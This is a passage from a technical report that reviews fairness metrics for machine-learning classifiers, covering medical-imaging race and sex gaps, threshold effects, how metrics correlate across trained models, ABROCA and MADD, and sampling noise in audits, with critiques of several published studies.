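Jones and colleagues found that removing attribute information helped most when they had blurred one group's images. It then raised accuracy for that group, but only in datasets where a network could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little when they had removed or mislabelled cases. Averaged over the three kinds of corruption, in datasets where the groups were easy to tell apart, it improved accuracy for the corrupted group and left the other group's unchanged. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy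 for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of disease and of the attribute are more closely entangled in those datasets, so removing the signs of the attribute also damages the signs of disease.

When they trained on unaltered data, removing attribute information either made no difference or reduced accuracy. They prove that this is expected whenever training and test data come from the same distribution. An ideal network encodes the attribute only if doing so helps it predict the labels, so removing the information makes predictions worse if the attribute was encoded and changes nothing if it wasn't. The proof assumes that networks encode only what is useful for the task, but real ones often encode more.

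The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show what happened to the error rates. A gap metric alone could also have hidden the damage, because a gap can stay the same or shrink while a model gets worse, as in Li and colleagues' census experiment.

### Ranking and thresholds

Most of these models give each image a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which the prediction is positive. Lowering the threshold finds more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ranking.

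Hospitals usually apply one threshold to everyone. An equalised odds gap can then arise either because the model ranks patients less well in one group or because one group's scores are higher overall. The next table gives an example of each. In both, the scores of sick and healthy patients follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, half of each group is sick, and the threshold is 1.

| | Mean score, healthy and sick | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Selection rate |
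|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scores, group 0 | 0.31, 2.31 | 0.92 | 90% | 25% | 83% | 57.5% |
| Shifted scores, group 1 | −0.31, 1.69 | 0.92 | 75% | 10% | 83% | 42.5% |
| Worse ranking, group 0 | 0, 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 50% |
| Worse ranking, group 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 50% |

The equalised odds difference is 0.15 in both examples. At this base rate, the metric has two parts, a selection-rate gap and an accuracy gap. Shifted scores produce only the selection-rate gap here, and worse ranking produces only the accuracy gap.

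The two examples need different remedies. In the example with shifted scores, the two groups have the same ROC curve but sit at different points on it. Thresholds of 1.31 for group 0 and 0.69 for group 1 would give both a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. No threshold can do this in the other example, because finding 84% of the sick patients in group 1 would mean false alarms for half of the healthy ones. As in the earlier example of reversing decisions at random, adjusting this model's decisions to satisfy equalised odds would only make predictions worse for group 0, and improving group 1's results requires a better model.

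In real cases, a shift can also cause an accuracy gap if it moves one group's scores far from the threshold that suits them. Two groups can also have the same AUROC but different ROC curves. Suppose healthy patients in both groups score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Sick patients average 2 in the first group, with a standard deviation of 1, and 3.16 in the second, with a standard deviation of 2. The AUROC is 0.92 in both groups. But at a threshold of 2, where both groups have a false positive rate of 2%, the model detects 50% of sick patients in the first group and 72% in the second.

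### A comparison of 133 models

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether gaps between groups come from how trained models rank cases or from using the same threshold for every group. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets and 13 publicly available encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. For each encoder and medical finding, they trained a simple classifier on those numbers without changing the encoder. They set each model's threshold to find 80% of positive cases in a validation set and applied that threshold to all groups.

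This gave 133 models: 117 for chest X-rays (nine encoders for each of 13 findings), eight for skin images and eight for retinal images. For each model, the researchers subtracted the lowest group value from the highest. They then estimated how large a difference chance alone would produce. The table shows the race gaps in the chest X-ray models. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which come from two US hospitals, are the only chest X-ray datasets in the study that record race.

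| | Both hospitals together | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.059 (0.035) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Median false positive rate gap (expected by chance) | 0.210 (0.030) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant true positive rate gap | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant false positive rate gap | 117 | 107 | 54 |

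Within each hospital, many models had a significant race gap in false positive rate, but none had a significant gap in ranking. Most of these gaps remained when the researchers compared only patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same direction.

Results for sex were similar. The gap in false positive rate was significant in 93 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert, but no AUROC gap was significant in either. Among the three other hospital datasets tested for sex differences, only the Spanish dataset PadChest had significant AUROC gaps, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight detect an enlarged heart, and they rank women's X-rays more accurately than men's. For age, by contrast, 64 of the 117 models had significant AUROC gaps within hospitals.

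An auditor who checked only equal opportunity would have found no significant race gap within either hospital, but the true positive rates may still have differed. Any given finding is absent from most X-rays, so estimates of the true positive rate use fewer images and are less precise than estimates of the false positive rate.

If shifted scores are the cause, the group with the lowest false positive rate should also have the lowest true positive rate. In MIMIC-CXR, one race group had both in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. The pattern was weaker in CheXpert, where it appeared in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance.

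The differences can be large. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients, and the median true positive rates were 50% and 70%. Suppose a model had these rates and 10% of the X-rays in each group showed the finding. It would correctly classify about 83% of the X-rays of Hispanic or Latino patients and 72% of those of white patients. An auditor relying on accuracy would conclude that the model worked better for Hispanic or Latino patients, although it missed half of their findings.

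Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the tests on 299 further models, which used 22 encoders they had trained on chest X-rays in different ways and one untrained encoder with random weights. Again, no race gap in AUROC was significant within either hospital, while the gap in false positive rate was significant in 259 models in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert. The median gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 0.096 for encoders trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group and 0.093 for the random encoder, close to the 0.092 for the public encoders. The encoder's training seems to have made little difference, although the researchers didn't measure how strongly each encoder encoded race.

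### How far the result goes

The finding that AUROC gaps disappear within hospitals is less secure than it looks from the number of significant gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues argue that the 40 significant gaps in the combined data may reflect differences between hospitals, because the race groups come from the two hospitals in different proportions. For example, all the Hispanic or Latino patients are in MIMIC-CXR. But the median AUROC gap in MIMIC-CXR was 0.060, almost the same as in the combined data. It was no longer significant at least partly because a single hospital has fewer patients, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples.

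In MIMIC-CXR, an AUROC gap typically had to reach about 0.08 to be statistically significant, even before the correction for testing many models. A gap of that size matters because, in the example with normal distributions, lowering a group's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.84 would reduce its accuracy from 84% to 76%. The researchers acknowledge that a non-significant gap is not evidence of equal performance. The same caution applies to skin and retinal images, where no AUROC gap was significant, but a gap by skin type, race or ethnicity typically had to reach between 0.07 and 0.10 to be significant.

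The 117 models also share test patients and often encoders, so their results are not independent. All are simple classifiers on fixed encoders with thresholds chosen the same way, and networks trained end to end for one task might behave differently. Two of the encoders were trained on some of the test X-rays, but leaving them out didn't change the main result.

The study doesn't show why the scores differ between race groups. The patients may differ. For example, among patients without a particular finding, those in one group may have other lung problems more often, which could make their X-rays look more abnormal and raise their scores.

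Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they didn't test any method of adjusting it. They cite a study in which Lotter set a separate threshold for each X-ray view. This reduced the race gap in true positive rate from 7.7 to 4.2 points in one model, and the gap in false positive rate from 9.2 to 7.9. Separate thresholds for each race group could reduce these gaps further, but they might mean treating patients with the same risk differently.

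## Whether the metrics agree across many trained models

Some researchers have trained large sets of models, calculated many metrics on each one and looked at which metrics rise and fall together. If two metrics always did so, an auditor would need only one of them. But which metrics move together depends on how the models in the set differ from each other.

Suppose half of each group is truly positive. The equal opportunity difference then equals the accuracy gap plus the selection-rate gap. A bank trains 100 models that are equally accurate for both groups but vary in the share of each group they approve. In every model, the equal opportunity difference equals the demographic parity difference, so their correlation is 1. The bank trains another 100 models that approve the same share of each group but vary in how accurately they classify applicants in one group. In these models, the equal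 opportunity difference equals the accuracy gap, while the demographic parity difference is always zero. A researcher would therefore conclude that the two metrics are interchangeable after seeing only the first set, or unrelated after seeing only the second.

### Twenty-six metrics in seven clusters

In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) calculated 26 metrics from the AIF360 toolkit on seven datasets. They trained a logistic regression model in three ways: without mitigation, with reweighing, and with a method that reduces a chosen fairness metric during training. They repeated this on 25 splits of each dataset, then clustered the metrics by rank correlation, ignoring its sign.

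The gaps in true and false positive rate clustered with the demographic parity difference, while the accuracy gap, calculated as a difference in error rates, fell in a separate cluster. So in these models, the two components of equalised odds behaved more like measures of prediction dependence than of unequal accuracy.

The next table shows whether the model without mitigation counted as fair on each dataset. Majumder and colleagues used AIF360's rule, which counts any difference between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair.

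| Metric | Cluster | Adult | COMPAS | German credit | Heart disease | Bank marketing | Student grades | Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 0 | Unfair | Fair | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 3 | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Demographic parity difference | 4 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
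| Equal opportunity difference | 4 | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Average odds difference | 4 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Average absolute odds difference | 1 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |

The accuracy gap and the demographic parity difference led to different conclusions on four of the seven datasets. In all four, an auditor who checked only the accuracy gap would have passed a model whose selection rates differed between groups by more than 10 percentage points.

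Some of the clusters are less meaningful than they look. The average absolute odds difference and the average odds difference are in different clusters, yet they led to the same verdict every time, and on COMPAS both had a median size of 0.252 before mitigation. They separate partly because the average odds difference is signed and can fall on either side of zero after mitigation, so −0.05 and 0.05 are far apart in one ranking and tied in the other. Cluster 6 contains only the model's overall selection rate, which doesn't compare groups. Majumder and colleagues give it an ideal value of zero, so every dataset counts as unfair by this metric.

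They also argue that formulas are a poor guide to how metrics behave, because selection-rate metrics share a cluster with error-rate metrics despite having different formulas. But this clustering can be expected from the formulas, since the selection-rate gap is a weighted sum of the gaps in true and false positive rate, plus a term for base rates. They explain why those two gaps move together by mistakenly equating the true positive rate with one minus the false positive rate, when it is one minus the false negative rate. A better explanation, which also applied to the COMPAS scores, is that a single cut-off is used for groups whose scores differ.

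Majumder and colleagues recommend reporting one metric from each relevant cluster. This is reasonable because it would make an auditor check accuracy as well as selection rates. But metrics in the same cluster can disagree. Cluster 4 contains both equal opportunity difference, which was 0.20 for Model 1 in the earlier lending example, and demographic parity difference, which was zero for the same model.

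### When mitigation closes one gap but not the other

Reweighing moved 13 of the 26 metrics closer to their ideal values on the Adult data and the other 13 further away. The next table gives median results, without signs, for the three datasets where Majumder and colleagues report exact values.

| Dataset and training | Demographic parity difference | Average odds difference | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
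| COMPAS, no mitigation | 0.264 | 0.252 | 0.033 |
| COMPAS, reweighing | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Heart disease, no mitigation | 0.356 | 0.162 | 0.108 |
| Heart disease, reweighing | 0.289 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| German credit, no mitigation | 0.164 | 0.221 | 0.059 |
| German credit, reweighing | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |

Reweighing reduced the first two metrics on every dataset, but reduced the accuracy gap only on COMPAS. The increase in the accuracy gap on the heart disease data may be noise, because each test set had only about 60 patients.

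The German credit result arose because the model approved about 97.5% of applicants after reweighing. Like the earlier one-class models, a model that approves everyone has gaps in accuracy and positive predictive value that both equal the difference in base rates, and here both medians are 0.059. The model had nearly stopped distinguishing between applicants, but an auditor who looked only at the first two columns would think that reweighing had worked perfectly.

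### Correlations among randomly varied models

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021), in *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, created more varied models by dividing each dataset into four cells, one for each combination of group and label, and drawing training examples from the cells in random proportions. They trained 1,000 models this way, discarded any with accuracy below 50%, calculated 16 metrics on the rest and repeated the process 30 times. They did this with five types of classifier on the Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing datasets.

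The correlations between metrics varied with the dataset and the type of classifier, and were generally weaker for neural networks than for linear models. A set of representative metrics chosen for one model may therefore not suit another, so Anahideh and colleagues offer a procedure for finding such a set instead of a fixed list.

Their sampling also affects the correlations. Changing the share of positives in one group's training data has much the same effect as moving that group's cut-off, as in Hinnefeld and Mammo's experiments. So many of the sampled models probably differ mainly in how often they select members of each group, like the first 100 models in the bank example.

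The study provides little evidence about accuracy gaps because its "error difference" divides each group's errors by the size of the whole sample instead of the size of the group. If a model is wrong about 10% of a group of 800 and 10% of a group of 200, the accuracy gap is zero, but this formula gives 0.06.

Anahideh and colleagues then tested how reducing one metric during training affects the others. On the German credit data, reducing the equal opportunity difference also reduced the demographic parity difference, which was highly correlated with it. Reducing equalised odds violations widened the predictive parity gap, although the correlation between the two was only 0.02. A near-zero correlation among sampled models therefore doesn't guarantee that reducing one metric will leave the other unchanged.

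They also warn, wrongly, that reducing the equal opportunity difference will worsen the gap in false negative rate because the two have a strong negative correlation. The two gaps are always the same size with opposite signs, so closing one closes the other.

Their proof that improving a representative metric improves the metrics it represents has a similar problem. It assumes that if two metrics have a correlation of 0.5, cutting one by 10 points cuts the other by 5, but correlation doesn't measure how much one metric changes when the other does. For example, if 10% of each group has a positive label and the false positive rates are equal, the demographic parity difference is always a tenth of the equal opportunity difference. Their correlation is 1, but cutting the equal opportunity difference by 10 points cuts the demographic parity difference by 1 point.

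### 256 attempts to reduce bias

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight mitigation methods to 32 tasks, which combine five datasets, several sensitive attributes and four types of model. For each metric, this gave 256 before-and-after changes, each averaged over 20 runs. Changes in the demographic parity difference, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference were all positively correlated with one another.

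The changes within each group explain why. The methods significantly lowered the privileged group's selection rate in 133 of the 256 cases, its true positive rate in 130 and its false positive rate in 117. They significantly raised the same rates for the unprivileged group in 164, 142 and 156 cases. Significant changes in the opposite direction occurred in no more than 19 cases for any rate. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, since one group gains favourable predictions while the other loses them.

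The methods mostly made it easier for one group to get a positive prediction and harder for the other. This moves all three rates in the same direction within each group, and all three fairness metrics shrink until the gap closes.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure accuracy gaps, but their average rates show how balanced accuracy changed. The next table gives the privileged group's average rate minus the unprivileged group's, in percentage points, for the original models and four of the methods. The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

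| Training | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average odds difference | Balanced accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 14.1 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 10.2 | −0.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 10.8 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 5.2 | −4.7 |
| Reweighing | 6.1 | −1.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Equalised odds processing | 7.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| FairSMOTE | 6.5 | −1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −1.9 |

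Before mitigation, the average models were about equally good at separating positives from negatives in both groups, and the difference was almost entirely in how readily they selected each one. The three metrics had little else to respond to, so their agreement was to be expected. (These are averages over 32 tasks, in which opposite gaps can cancel, so some individual tasks may have had large gaps in balanced accuracy.)

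The gap in true positive rate can be misleading on its own. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model can't recover the sensitive attribute from its predictions, reduced the average gap to half a point. But the gap in false positive rate hardly changed, and a balanced accuracy gap of almost five points appeared in favour of the unprivileged group.

The correlations therefore don't show how the metrics would respond to a change in accuracy. If the bank in the earlier example collected better data on group 1 and raised Model 1's performance for that group to the level of group 0, the accuracy gap and the equal opportunity difference would both fall from 0.20 to zero. The demographic parity difference and the average odds difference would stay at zero. The average odds difference is zero before the change because the differences in true and false positive rates cancel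 out.

### Training a model for equal accuracy

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, reversed the usual approach by training some models to be equally accurate and measuring the effect on the other metrics. Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. During training, it adds a penalty proportional to the mutual information between the sensitive attributes and one of three things:

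- the prediction, to enforce demographic parity
- the prediction among truly positive people, to enforce equal opportunity
- whether the prediction is correct, to enforce equal accuracy.

They tested all three penalties on the Adult data, using eight groups defined by sex, race and relationship status. Without a penalty, the accuracy gap between every pair of groups was already below 0.2, a limit Monnier and colleagues treat as acceptable. The differences in selection rate and true positive rate fell below it only with a penalty.

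With a penalty on unequal accuracy, the accuracy gaps shrank towards zero, but demographic parity differences improved only slightly and equal opportunity differences became considerably worse.

Monnier and colleagues attribute this to an inherent incompatibility between the fairness criteria, and unequal base rates can produce one. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A model that finds 60% of high earners and correctly classifies 93% of low earners in both sexes satisfies equalised odds, but it is 6.6 points more accurate for women because a larger share of them are low earners. One way to equalise accuracy without changing the false positive rates is to find more of the high-earning men and fewer of the high-earning women. This takes a large change because high earners are a minority. If the average of the two true positive rates stays at 60%, they have to move to about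 76% for men and 44% for women, which creates a gap of about 31 points.

Mutual information doesn't put the three criteria on a common scale, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. It can't exceed the uncertainty in the variable being tested, so its maximum is lower for a variable that rarely changes, such as correctness in a very accurate model. The researchers still compare the starting values of 0.0037 for demographic parity and 0.0019 for equal accuracy, and conclude that the original model was less biased on accuracy. These two values don't establish that conclusion, but it is probably right because the ordinary gaps also show less bias on accuracy.

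Monnier and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one, using two measures of demographic parity: mutual information, and the sum of the gaps between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. At a moderate penalty, the earlier method reduced the sum of gaps from 1.10 to 0.021 but apparently raised mutual information from 0.028 to 0.32. They take this as evidence that the measures capture bias differently. But 0.021 and 0.32 can't both describe the same yes-or-no predictions. If every group's selection rate is within about two percentage points of the overall rate, the predictions carry almost no information about group membership, so at least one of the values is probably wrong.

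### Comparing scores at every threshold

The metrics discussed so far depend on the threshold that turns scores into predictions, but researchers who study predictions of student performance often use two metrics that don't depend on a threshold.

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area. They define unfairness as a difference in accuracy between groups and tested the metric on data from 44 online courses with over four million learners. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' ROC curves:

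ABROCA = ∫ |ROC₀(t) − ROC₁(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here ROC(t) is a group's true positive rate when its false positive rate is t. If one group's curve is always above the other's, ABROCA equals the difference in AUROC. If the curves cross, ABROCA is larger than that difference, so it can detect differences that a comparison of AUROC values would miss. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) found in simulations that ABROCA can also be large by chance when there is no bias.

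*Is Your Model "MADD"?* (Verger, Lallé and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other metric, the model absolute density distance (MADD). MADD is the area between the two groups' distributions of predicted probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they don't overlap. Like demographic parity, it doesn't use true labels, but it compares predicted probabilities instead of selection rates. At any threshold, the gap between the groups' selection rates is at most half the MADD.

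The next table shows both metrics for the previous section's two examples, shifted scores and worse ranking. It adds a third example, in which the members of group 1 receive group 0's scores at random. Half of each group is truly positive, and the threshold is 1.

| | Accuracy gap | Selection-rate gap | Equalised odds difference | ABROCA | MADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scores | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
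| Worse ranking in group 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Random scores in group 1 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0 |

ABROCA doesn't detect the shifted scores because the groups share an ROC curve. MADD doesn't detect the random scores, which are the score-level version of the company that drew names from a hat. MADD also responds to differences in the score distributions that don't affect selection rates at the chosen threshold. In the second example, it is 0.30 even though the selection rates are equal, because the model gives group 1 fewer very high and very low scores.

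In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, Kim and Kim (2025) calculated both metrics on data from the Open University in England, with disability as the sensitive attribute. They compared a model that uses disability, one that doesn't, and one that also leaves out features that disability influences.

| Model | ABROCA | MADD |
|---|---|---|
| Uses disability | 0.102 | 0.587 |
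| Leaves out disability | 0.022 | 0.319 |
| Also leaves out features influenced by disability | 0.018 | 0.276 |

ABROCA and MADD rank the models in the same order, but with only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six. Leaving out disability cut ABROCA by 79% but MADD by 46%. In the last model, the groups' ROC curves are close together, but a MADD of 0.276 still allows a selection-rate gap of up to 14 percentage points at some threshold.

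ABROCA disagrees much more with metrics that depend on a threshold. Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, trained six models on each of five datasets. For one dataset, they predicted whether US law students would pass the bar exam and compared the results for white and non-white students. They measure equalised odds by adding the gaps in true and false positive rate, but the table uses the larger gap, as elsewhere in this report.

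| Model | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalised odds difference | Gap in positive predictive value | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.034 |
| Decision tree | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.034 |
| Agarwal's method | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.037 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.083 |
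| AdaFair | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.082 |

ABROCA ranks the models in almost the opposite order to the equalised odds difference, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Naive Bayes is the least fair model by equalised odds and the fairest by ABROCA. Its gaps in true and false positive rate are 0.47 and 0.34, so it is much more likely to predict that white students will pass. But it ranks students about equally well within each group, as in the example of shifted scores.

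AdaFair, a method designed to satisfy equalised odds, has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5 and an accuracy of 89%, the share of students who pass, so it appears to predict that everyone will pass. If so, its accuracy gap equals its gap in positive predictive value, and it is 19 points more accurate for white students. Demographic parity and equalised odds still give it a perfect score, as they did for the same failure in the German credit data, and Le Quy and colleagues call it the best model on fairness.

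On a second dataset, of US students' reading scores, the rank correlation between the two metrics was only −0.31, so the near-reversal isn't a general rule. Each result comes from six models and a single split of the data.

### An index of disagreement

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes the Fairness Disagreement Index, a single number that measures how much fairness metrics conflict. The study uses face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z), not by a demographic attribute.

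To calculate the index, Alsayed rescales each metric so that the lowest group value is 0 and the highest is 1. For each pair of metrics, D is the average difference between the groups' rescaled values, and R is the average difference between their ranks. The index is the average of ½(D + R) over all pairs. A value of 0 means perfect agreement, and Alsayed treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

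The published values are between 1.10 and 1.14 for one face recognition model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another. Alsayed concludes that conflict is a fundamental property of evaluation with several metrics. But the study's own group results show the metrics agreeing:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
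| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Group A does best and group D worst on all three metrics, with B and C in the same order between them. The index should therefore be close to zero, but it isn't, because the formula ranks the groups from highest to lowest on every metric, even though high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad. Group A therefore comes first on accuracy and last on both error rates, which the formula treats as the greatest possible conflict.

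The next table recalculates the index from these results, first as defined and then with accuracy replaced by the error rate.

| Pair of metrics | D, R with accuracy | D, R with error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (or error rate) and false positive rate | 0.71, 2 | 0.05, 0 |
| Accuracy (or error rate) and false negative rate | 0.69, 2 | 0.02, 0 |
| False positive rate and false negative rate | 0.05, 0 | 0.05, 0 |
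| **Index** | **0.91** | **0.02** |

Almost all the disagreement disappears when every metric's scale runs in the same direction. This doesn't prove that the published values have the same flaw, because they are for different thresholds from the group results. But Alsayed reports that the ranking part of the index stayed constant across thresholds, which a reversed scale would tend to produce.

The group results also contain an error. Accuracy is a weighted average of one minus the false positive rate and one minus the false negative rate, so group A's accuracy must be between 0.95 and 0.97, not 0.90. The accuracies of the other three groups are too low as well.

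Alsayed does report one real conflict. As the threshold rises, the gap in false positive rate approaches zero while the gap in false negative rate approaches one. With a strict enough threshold, the model almost never matches photographs of two different people, whatever their group, but it fails to recognise nearly everyone in one group while still recognising people in another. An auditor who checked only false matches would find almost no difference between the groups, even though the equalised odds difference would be close to its maximum.

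## Sampling noise and wrong labels

Any fairness metric calculated on a test set is an estimate, because another sample from the same population would give a somewhat different value and some of the labels may be wrong. Two metrics that respond equally to a group difference in theory may therefore differ in how well they detect it in practice.

### How much the gaps vary by chance

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. For a gap between two groups' rates, r₀ and r₁, calculated from n₀ and n₁ people:

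standard error = √[r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ + r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁]

Suppose a test set has 500 people from each of two groups, and 10% of each group is truly positive. Suppose also that a model has a selection rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups. The selection-rate gap uses all 500 people per group, so its standard error is 0.025. The gap in true positive rate uses only the 50 positives per group, so its standard error is 0.08, about three times as large.

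But the gap in true positive rate may also be much larger than the selection-rate gap. At a base rate of 10%, an isolated gap in accuracy or selection rate produces a gap in true positive rate five times its size. The next table compares three unfair models on this test set:

- Model A finds 45 of the 50 positives in group 0 and 35 in group 1, with 65 and 55 false positives. It has a selection-rate gap but no accuracy gap.
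- Model B is the same except that the groups' false positives are swapped. It has an accuracy gap but no selection-rate gap.
- Model C finds 42 and 38 positives, with 78 and 42 false positives. Both of its rates are 8 points higher in group 0.

Each cell gives the true gap, followed by the test's approximate power, which is its chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. Where the true gap is zero, the 5% is the chance of a false alarm.

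| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 (73%) | 0.02 (17%) | 0.04 (35%) | 0 (5%) |
| Model B | 0.20 (73%) | −0.02 (17%) | 0 (5%) | 0.04 (45%) |
| Model C | 0.08 (17%) | 0.08 (94%) | 0.08 (89%) | −0.06 (83%) |

For Model A, an auditor is twice as likely to find a significant gap in true positive rate as in selection rate, even though the overall difference is in selection rate. For Model C, the gap in true positive rate is no larger than its standard error, so the auditor would usually miss it.

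The equalised odds difference is equally likely to detect Models A and B, so it remains equally sensitive to the two kinds of difference despite sampling noise. This assumes that both groups have the same number of truly negative people in the test set. Positives and negatives are different people, so chance errors in the two gaps are independent. Swapping the false positives only reverses the sign of one gap, which doesn't affect the metric.

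### How many people an audit needs

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that auditors of medical models decide in advance how large a difference they would accept, and call a model fair only if the data rule out anything larger. In the paper's examples, the ratio of the two groups' rates must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

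One calculation of the sample size needed assumed that a quarter of patients were in the disadvantaged group and that the model performed equally well for both groups. For an 80% chance of confirming equal true positive rates, an auditor would need about 600 patients if half had the disease, 3,100 if 10% had it and 30,700 if 1% had it. Confirming equal true negative rates would take only 300 to 600. A test set may therefore be large enough to check for equal true negative rates but too small to check for equal true positive rates, and equalised odds requires both. In one lung cancer study of 1,465 patients, only 6% had Asian ancestry and a quarter had the mutation that the model was meant to detect. That leaves about 22 Asian patients for estimating the true positive rate.

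Ratios can also give different results depending on whether they compare the cases a model finds or the cases it misses. If a model finds 75% of cases in one group and 90% in the other, the ratio is 0.83, which is acceptable. But it misses 25% and 10%, a ratio of 2.5, which is far outside the limits. Watson and colleagues calculate that confirming equality would take about 1,200 patients using the share found and 11,100 using the share missed, although the two shares contain the same information. Differences between rates avoid this problem because the gap is 15 percentage points either way.

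Even selection rates are hard to compare in very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed limits on the demographic parity difference with a significance test that accounts for group size. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, the test can't detect a disadvantage to a group of fewer than 35, even if the model rejects every member. An unbiased model would reject everyone in a group of 35 about 2.5% of the time. Groups this small are common when auditors combine attributes such as race, sex and age. In the diabetes data used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 people.

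Estimates of the sample size needed also depend on the statistical method. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that establishing a 5-point accuracy gap with 95% confidence would take more than 11,900 examples. That is almost four times as many as in WinoBias, a dataset for measuring gender bias in language models. But the figure comes from a very cautious bound and assumes the largest possible variance. In an ordinary large-sample test with two equal groups, an observed gap of that size would be significant with about 1,500 examples, fewer than WinoBias contains.

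### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose the model in the first example treats both groups alike. Its estimated gap in true positive rate would average zero over many test sets, because positive and negative errors cancel out. The equalised odds difference ignores the signs and takes the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rate, so its chance errors don't cancel. It would average about 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the absolute demographic parity difference. If an auditor accepted differences of up to 0.1, the model would fail on equalised odds in about one test set in six and on demographic parity in fewer than one in 10,000.

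*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this upward bias affects six common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the one Fairlearn uses, the largest group value minus the smallest. In one simulation, 5,000 people were divided into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller. A model whose performance varied equally by age and by language could seem less fair by language because there were more languages than age groups.

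Their correction uses the variance of the group rates, because the effect of chance on it has a simple formula:

expected variance of the estimated rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error

An auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. With two groups, this is the same as subtracting the squared standard error of the gap from the squared gap. If the estimated gap in true positive rate is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.08, the corrected gap is √(0.0100 − 0.0064), or 0.06. If the result of the subtraction is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. This is sensible, but it biases the estimate slightly upward when the true gap is zero.

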